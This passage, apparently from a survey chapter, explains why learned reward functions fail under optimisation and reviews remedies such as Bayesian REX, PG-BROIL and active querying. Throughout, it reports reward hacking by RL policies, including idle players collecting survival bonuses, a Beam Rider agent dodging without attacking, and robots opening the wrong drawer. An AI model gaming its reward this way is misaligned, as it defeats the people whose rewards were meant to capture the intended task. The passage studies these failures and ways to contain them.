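The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The table converts the measured distances into approximate correlations.

| Reward | Distance on training states | Correlation | Distance on states visited in reinforcement learning | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.89 | 0.598 | 0.28 |
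| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.91 | 0.707 | 0.00 |
| Correct labels (Feeding) | 0.165 | 0.95 | 0.130 | 0.97 |
| Noisy labels (Feeding) | 0.136 | 0.96 | 0.164 | 0.95 |
| Food hidden (Feeding) | 0.684 | 0.06 | 0.699 | 0.02 |

The larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward on the training states but unrelated to it on the states that mattered. The noisy labels produced a similar reversal, but the change in correlation is so small that it can hardly explain the collapse in performance by itself. By contrast, the reward that couldn't observe the food was already poor on the training states, so comparing it with the true reward there would have revealed the problem before any policy had trained on it.

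The learned reward becomes less accurate after training because the optimiser changes which states the policy visits. Test pairs are sampled at random from the recordings, whereas reinforcement learning moves the policy towards the states with the highest learned reward. These include the states whose reward the network overestimates most, and large overestimates are likely in states that never appeared in training. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it has to score. Here, unlike in ordinary distribution shift, the model's own errors cause the difference.

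*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same process in language models. The reward model is trained on answers from the original policy but then scores answers from an updated policy, which moves further from the original with every round of training. The reward that best fits the old answers is therefore generally not the one that best fits the new ones.

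A learned reward may also seem sound only because it was tested with the policy trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied the failures that occur when a finished reward is used to train a new, randomly initialised policy, which they call *relearning failures*. The new policy can reach states that the first policy never visited while the reward was being learned. T-REX and D-REX always train a new policy on a frozen reward, so this harder test reflects how they are normally used.

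### How a small error permits a large loss

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* by Fluri and colleagues (2025), which *CriticHack* cites on this point, proves that if a learned reward's average error on the data is low enough, the policy's *regret*, its shortfall from the best possible return, must also be low. But it also proves that for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic datasets on which a reward with that error can still lead to high regret.

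A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose that there are finitely many states, that every state makes up at least a share $p$ of the data, and that the average size of the reward's error is $\epsilon$. The error in any one state is then at most $\epsilon/p$, since a larger one would push up the average. A policy that is optimal for the learned reward therefore falls short by at most

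$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{2\epsilon}{p\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and a state with a true reward of 0 makes up a thousandth of the data. If the learned reward is perfect except that it gives this state slightly more than 1, its average error is only about 0.001. A policy optimised for the learned reward will stay in that state forever if it can, losing up to 100 units of return, the maximum possible. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10 units, the average error would have to be below 0.00005. In robot control, many states never appear in the data, so $p$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

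Something similar happens in Zhu and colleagues' four-action example, where the ordinary learner fails however many comparisons it has. The fitted reward's error shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but only under a measure that gives little weight to directions the comparisons rarely test.

### Optimising a little and optimising a lot

The damage a flawed reward does also depends on how strongly the policy optimises it. Suppose the clumsy runner's policy produces three kinds of run. Half are falls, with true and learned returns of 0. Another 49 per cent are good runs, with a true return of 10 and a learned return of 4. The last 1 per cent are headlong dives, with a true return of 0 and a learned return of 8. Among randomly chosen pairs of runs whose true returns differ, the learned reward orders 98 per cent correctly.

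One standard way to model optimisation of strength $\eta$ is to multiply the probability of each run by $e^{\eta \hat{J}}$, where $\hat{J}$ is its learned return, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

| Strength $\eta$ | Good runs | Dives | Average learned return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 1% | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 12% | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 47% | 52% | 6.1 | 4.7 |
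| 2 | 2% | 98% | 7.9 | 0.2 |

The learned return rises all the way. The true return rises at first, because good runs replace falls, and then collapses as dives replace good runs. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, give the general rule for this model:

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[J] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta\big(J, \hat{J}\big).$$

The average true return $J$ rises exactly as long as true and learned returns are positively correlated among the runs that the policy *currently* produces. An accuracy test measures agreement at the start of optimisation, when most of the variation is between falls and good runs. By the end, the only variation left is between good runs and dives, and the learned reward always ranks the dives higher.

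Bakshi and Bose measured the effect in simulated robots that plan ahead. At each step, the planner takes the next 20 actions that a cloned policy would choose, makes 256 random variations of this plan and scores each with the learned reward. It then averages the variations, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and executes the first action. A *temperature* setting controls how strongly the average favours the highest-scoring variations. The planner could use the exact simulator to predict each variation's results, so wrong predictions about physics can't explain the failures. The table gives true returns.

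| Task and source of labels | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

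Harder search on the learned reward lowered the true return in every row. In HalfCheetah, as with the runner, gentle search raised the true return and hard search reduced it. Hopper is weaker evidence, because hard search did badly there even with the true reward. The planner looks only 20 steps ahead and doesn't foresee later falls.

The starkest result came from the drawer task with human labels. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing their scores, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6 per cent of the pairs they could decide. The reward learned from these labels was 97 per cent accurate on held-out pairs, the highest of any in the study. Under hard search, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, with the arm pulling at the air about 10 centimetres in front of the handle. The cloned policy alone opened the drawer in all 10 of its runs.

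The cause seems to be the 55 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. When the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when they left out those 55 and put the rest in true order. Leaving out 55 random pairs instead did not do the same harm. A planner that chooses among 256 slight variations of one plan needs a reward that ranks very similar runs correctly. People find those comparisons hardest, and an accuracy figure for decided pairs leaves them out.

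Accuracy also poorly predicted how well a reward ranked the plans the planner considered. The drawer reward with 500 simulated labels was 88 per cent accurate, but the correlation between true and learned returns across the 256 plans was only 0.07. For Hopper, that correlation was 0.66, although the learned reward hardly correlated with the true reward on the labelled data.

Harder search can also help, raising the return from 295 to between 375 and 392 on a window-opening task. With 2,000 simulated labels instead of 500, it was no longer harmful on the drawer task, but it still was on the plate task.

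The researchers also prove a limit on the damage. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the reward's errors across the $N$ plans. If the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best-scored $k$ of them, its true gain over a random choice can differ from the gain it expects by at most

$$\sigma_e \sqrt{\frac{N}{k} - 1}.$$

With 256 plans, this is $\sigma_e$ for the best half, $3.9\,\sigma_e$ for the best 16 and $16\,\sigma_e$ for the single best. The same reward can therefore do 16 times as much damage when the search selects the single best plan as when it selects the best half.

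A policy's success rate may not reveal the problem either, as *CriticHack* found in simulation. The researchers trained a policy to open the middle one of several drawers, with Robometer as the reward. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the reward was instead a signal that the correct drawer was open, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong openings by only 1.6.

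Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong openings and 0.32 over all runs. In the model above, an outcome becomes more common at first if its average learned return is higher than the average over all runs. Successes and wrong openings both met this condition, as the good runs and the dives do in the runner's case, so both replaced the many attempts that had opened nothing.

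Robometer still looked accurate overall, scoring a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, because most failures were attempts that got nowhere and were easy to recognise. It scored a success above an attempt at the wrong opening only 54 per cent of the time. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube while a nearly identical one stood beside it. The researchers used the scores of the untrained policy to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong cube from 20 to 69 per cent in the arrangement they predicted, and eliminated the error in the other two.

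## Can errors in the learned reward be detected or contained?

The spinning arm and the robot that stacked the wrong cube both did well under the rewards they were trained on, so a user who sees only the learned return gets no warning of such failures. Many rewards fit any given ranking, and comparing several of them could provide a warning. If they give a policy very different returns, there is little reason to trust any one of them alone.

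### Sampling rewards that fit the ranking

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) developed this idea into Bayesian REX in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Bayesian REX produces a large sample of rewards instead of the single reward T-REX produces, and rewards that fit the ranking better appear more often in the sample.

Sampling entire networks would take too long, so the researchers first train a network that turns each game screen into 64 features, then freeze it. The network learns these features from the T-REX ranking loss and from tasks that need no labels, such as predicting which action came between two screens. The ranking loss was essential, since without it the final policies scored 0 in Enduro and at most 180 in Beam Rider.

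The reward is then a weighted sum of the frozen features, and only the weights $w$ remain uncertain. If $\Phi_i$ is the sum of the features over trajectory $\tau_i$, the probability of a set of weights given the ranking is

$$P(w \mid \text{ranking}) \;\propto\; P(w) \prod_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\, w \cdot (\Phi_j - \Phi_i)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a constant $\beta$ for how reliable the comparisons are. The program samples weights with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk. At each step it proposes a small change to the weights, which it always accepts if the change makes them more probable and otherwise accepts only some of the time. Since the feature sums never change, each step takes little arithmetic, and a laptop can generate 100,000 sets of weights in about five minutes. Older Bayesian methods for IRL need a full round of reinforcement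 learning for every set, which takes over ten hours on Atari.

To assess a policy, the researchers record 100 of its games, average the feature sums, and use that average to compute the policy's return under each sampled reward. They report the mean of these returns and the 5th percentile, a pessimistic figure because 95 per cent of the sampled rewards give a higher return.

Suppose that every ranked run kept the robot upright, so the ranking contains no information about leaning back. Five sampled rewards all give 1 point per metre, but they give between −2 and 2 points per second of leaning back. Two gaits each cover 10 metres, and one of them leans back for 5 seconds:

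| Points per second of leaning back | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright gait | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leaning gait | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The means are equal, but the worst case shows that the leaning gait depends on something nobody has judged.

If the features did not record leaning, both gaits would get 10 points from every reward and the sample would not show the risk. Good features are one of three assumptions Brown and colleagues state for their bounds. Another is that the random walk mixes well, meaning it covers all the plausible weights. A walk that stayed among weights that make leaning worth about 1 point would make the leaning gait look safe. The third is that the preferences are accurate, since consistent mistakes would put the same error in all the sampled rewards. The spread of the sample also depends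 on $\beta$, which the researchers set to 1 on Atari and 50 in their grid worlds, so the 95 per cent should not be taken too literally.

The researchers tested the method on five Atari games with the same twelve demonstrations per game that T-REX had used. They trained one policy on the mean of the sampled rewards and another on the most probable reward.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Average reward | Most probable reward |
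|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 390.7 | 393.1 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 487.7 | 135.0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 734.7 | 606.0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 |

Both policies beat the best demonstration in every game, although one did so by only 6 points in Seaquest. The average reward also beat T-REX in three games, but the sampling may not be the reason, because Bayesian REX had richer features and did not pass its rewards through a sigmoid. Averaging made a large difference only in Enduro. (The paper's appendix swaps the last two columns, but a separate evaluation of the two Enduro policies, with scores of 497 and 134, supports the order shown here.)

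### Policies that exploit the reward

Brown and colleagues then looked for a policy that would score well under the learned rewards without playing the game. Because Bayesian REX compares whole games, a reward that includes a small survival bonus can also fit the ranking here. In Beam Rider, a player who does nothing can collect that bonus for 99,994 steps, until the emulator stops the game. The table compares doing nothing, which has a true score of 0 in every game, with the most trained of four PPO checkpoints.

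| Game | Mean, checkpoint | Mean, doing nothing | 5th percentile, checkpoint | 5th percentile, doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6 | 102.5 | 31.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 13.9 | 41.2 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 526.2 | 245.9 | 192.9 | −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 55.8 | 2,471.6 | 25.3 | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 150.5 | 18.8 | 63.8 | 3.8 |

In Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean was enough to show that the idle player was poor. The 5th percentile corrected a misleading mean in Beam Rider and, less clearly, in Breakout, where it still ranked the idle player above the weakest checkpoint. In Seaquest, both the mean and the 5th percentile were badly wrong.

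Dividing the total learned reward by the length of the game helps explain the difference. In Beam Rider, an idle step earned 0.001 on average and a step taken by the checkpoint earned 0.019, so this calculation would have exposed the exploit without any sampling. In Seaquest, both averages were about 0.025, so idling earned about as much per step as competent play.

The 5th percentile can also raise a false alarm. In Breakout, the policy trained on the most probable reward had a true score of 401, over twelve times that of the best demonstration, but its 5th percentile was −370, far below that of doing nothing. Brown and colleagues suggest this happened because no demonstration had reached the top layers of bricks, so the ranking couldn't rule out that hitting them was bad. This is a serious problem for any learner meant to surpass its demonstrations, because unusually good play differs from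 the demonstrations as much as an exploit does.

Adding two ranked games fixed the ratings in Breakout. One was played by the good policy and ranked above the original twelve, and the other was an idle game ranked below them. The 5th percentiles changed to 289 for the good policy and −13.5 for doing nothing. In Seaquest, adding a single idle game was enough. The correction takes only one or two extra games, but somebody has to watch the new behaviour and judge it, which T-REX was meant to avoid.

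Doing nothing is also an exploit that the researchers thought of themselves. A policy that has been trained on the learned reward is a harder test, and they report one for the first 2,000 steps of Beam Rider:

| Policy trained on | Mean | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135.2 |
| The Bayesian REX reward | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649.4 |
| An earlier version of that reward | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2.2 |

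The last policy had learned to dodge back and forth between two lines of enemy fire without attacking, and it correctly ranked last under the sampled rewards. But the policy trained on the current reward ranked first, with less than a third of the best true score. The 5th percentile did not reveal the problem with this policy, which had been optimised against the same set of rewards.

Methods of estimating uncertainty that take less computation had different faults. An ensemble of five T-REX networks gave a policy that does nothing the lowest mean in all five games, including Seaquest, but in Breakout it rated two policies with true scores of about 400 below a checkpoint that scored 2. Dropout, which imitates an ensemble by switching off random parts of one network, rated doing nothing above every other policy in Breakout and Seaquest.

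### Optimising for the bad cases

A learner can also take the uncertainty into account while it trains. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, do this with an algorithm called PG-BROIL, which maximises

$$\lambda \cdot \text{mean return} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{mean return under the worst rewards}.$$

The worst rewards are usually the 5 or 10 per cent of the sample under which the policy does worst. The learner ignores risk when $\lambda = 1$ and considers only these rewards when $\lambda = 0$. Suppose the leaning gait covers 12 metres instead of 10. Its mean return is then 12 and its worst is 2, so the learner prefers it to the upright gait only if $12\lambda + 2(1-\lambda) > 10$, or $\lambda > 0.8$.

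*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) introduced this objective, and Javed and colleagues extended it to continuous states and actions. After each batch of runs, PG-BROIL scores the runs under every sampled reward and gives extra weight in the next update to the rewards under which they score worst. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and extra weight on the worst 5 per cent, each of those rewards counts six times as much as each of the others. This takes more computation but no extra runs.

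In one test, a robot had to collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of a grey border. It learned from three comparisons and three features: being in the white area, being in the grey area, and picking up rubbish. In another test, a robot arm had to reach a target without entering a region that no demonstration had entered. The table gives averages per attempt.

| Policy optimised for | Rubbish collected | Steps in the grey border | Steps at the target | Steps in the unknown region |
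|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Mean of the sampled rewards | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL's objective | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The best-fitting reward gave a small positive weight to the white area, and the researchers think the robot mostly stayed there to collect that reward. Some of the sampled rewards gave the area a negative weight, so under PG-BROIL picking up rubbish was the only reliable source of reward. The unknown region is like leaning back in the earlier example. Its sampled weights ranged from −1 to 1 with a positive average, so the risk-neutral learner often entered it.

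These gains are large, but they come from small problems with two or three hand-made features each. The features included everything relevant, which removes the hardest part of Bayesian REX. For the rubbish task and a third test, Atari Boxing, the researchers report results for the best value of $\lambda$, which a user would need the true reward to find. In a second set of trials on the rubbish task, reported in the appendix, PG-BROIL spent 2.0 steps in the grey border, more than either rival method in the table.

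Like T-REX, PG-BROIL needs no more human judgements after the initial ranking. But its caution can prevent it from surpassing the demonstrator, which is T-REX's other aim. A learner that maximised only its performance in the bad cases would have rejected the 401-point Breakout policy.

Javed and colleagues derive a variant that subtracts the demonstrator's return under each sampled reward, which may reduce this conflict. Suppose the demonstrator covers 8 metres and leans back for 5 seconds. The 12-metre leaning gait is then 4 points better under all five rewards, because the uncertain points for leaning cancel out. The 10-metre upright gait ranges from 12 points better to 8 points worse. The learner therefore imitates the demonstrator where the rewards disagree and tries to do better where they agree.

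*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) presents a method that reduces the reward wherever the learner's model or the human preferences are uncertain. The method cut reward hacking by 93.6 per cent in grid worlds and kept safety violations near zero with up to 30 per cent label noise.

All these methods assume that uncertainty is high where the reward is wrong. But when the larger cube was always red, every sampled reward could wrongly favour red cubes, leaving no uncertainty to reveal the error. Similarly, if the sampled rewards are all straight lines fitted to runs of 1, 2 and 3 metres, they all score running past the mark at 5 metres higher than stopping at it.

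### Staying near the recordings

Another remedy is to penalise the policy for visiting states that the recordings don't cover. Tien and colleagues trained a discriminator to distinguish the states and actions in the reward's training data from those of a policy trained on that reward. They used its output to estimate how far a new policy had strayed from the training data, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward. They tried multiples from 0.01 to 10, and the penalty made performance worse.

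Their explanation is that the policy exploited the penalty as well. The discriminator was another learned function with errors of its own, and they didn't update it as the new policy trained. If the policy finds strange behaviour that the discriminator misclassifies as coming from the recordings, the penalty turns into a bonus. Continuing to train the discriminator, as Rank2Reward does, should correct such errors. That requires more practice runs but no new human judgements.

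A fixed penalty may work better when the search is weaker. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies one to language models that write several answers and keep the one with the highest learned reward. A small network learns to predict the features that a frozen network computes for familiar text. Its prediction error, which is larger on unfamiliar text, serves as the penalty. The penalty reduced reward hacking, perhaps because choosing among a limited number of answers offers fewer chances to exploit errors in the penalty than reinforcement learning does.

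Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on stored data without new runs, restricts the policy more firmly. TROFI showed that it can work well with a T-REX reward. But Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that the reward often has little effect on the results of such tests. They replaced every reward in 17 standard datasets with zero or with a constant. On four of the five Hopper datasets, the constant led to slightly higher returns than the true reward. With a reward of zero, the algorithm they used reduces to behavioural cloning. Staying near good recordings can therefore protect a policy from a bad reward simply by limiting the reward's influence, but this also limits how much a good reward can improve the policy.

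The reward mattered more when the data were varied. In a maze where the recorded agent had travelled between random points, training with the true reward gave a score of 134.6, while the best trivial reward gave 34.5. With such data, a learner can combine pieces of different recordings into new behaviour. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random runs of CartPole, in which the pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 steps out of 200. A policy trained offline on a reward learned from comparisons of these runs reached 111 steps. So a policy can stay close to its data and still do much better than a typical recording.

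### Asking for more comparisons

The two extra rankings in Breakout suggest a procedure of repeatedly training a policy, asking someone to judge what it does, and correcting the reward. Tien and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this with simulated judgements. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy and compared them with one another and with all the original runs. Even with their smallest set of original runs, which contained 40, this would mean 445 new comparisons per round. They then briefly retrained both the reward and the policy. The reward still had a very low test error, but the policy performed poorly.

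This is consistent with the Breakout result, where the researchers corrected the rating of an exploit they already knew and did not train a new policy on the corrected reward. In Tien and colleagues' test, the policy could respond to each correction by finding another exploit. Their test was small, and Christiano and colleagues did train successful policies with comparisons collected throughout training. But Tien and colleagues' test shows that collecting new comparisons on the policy's own behaviour doesn't guarantee success.

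Choosing comparisons carefully can make each one more useful. Shin and colleagues train an ensemble of reward networks on a few comparisons, then ask for a preference between the two stored clips whose ranking the networks disagree on most. If a share $p$ of the networks ranks the first clip higher, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for a three-to-two split among five networks and zero if they all agree. The table shows the returns of offline policies on the five tasks where a trivial reward did badly, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

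| Task | Random pairs (T-REX) | Pairs with most disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 |

Choosing by disagreement did better on four of the five tasks. The exception was merging traffic, although the paper's discussion claims an improvement on all five. These labels came from the true reward, but in a pilot study with six people the method scored 122.6 in the medium maze, not far below the true reward's 134.6.

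Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC, gets more labels from each answer by keeping a sorted list of runs. It selects the run whose place in the list would reveal most about the reward, then asks for comparisons to find that place. About five answers are enough to place a new run in a list of 30, and its position implies how it compares with all 30.

With the same budget of comparisons, IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning on all six tasks, although the evidence was weak on two of them. In the test where the ordinary method failed in 6 of 25 training runs, IMPEC failed in 2, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The researchers kept the simulated judge's error rate low and warn that the method may be sensitive to mistakes. A single wrong answer can put a run in the wrong part of the list and create many false labels.

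Both methods choose from a fixed pool of recordings, so people can give all the answers before any policy trains on the final reward. This is safer than running an untested policy on a real robot, but the pool can't include an exploit that no recorded policy has found. This approach also takes more supervision than T-REX.

### Removing misleading inputs

Removing distractor features from the reward network's input requires no new comparisons, and it helped the spinning arm but not the feeding robot. Tien and colleagues could identify those features because they had the formula for the true reward, but a user without it may not know which inputs are irrelevant. Camera images don't come with a list of features to remove, and a designer would have to know in advance that, for example, the colour of the cubes is irrelevant and hide it from the network.
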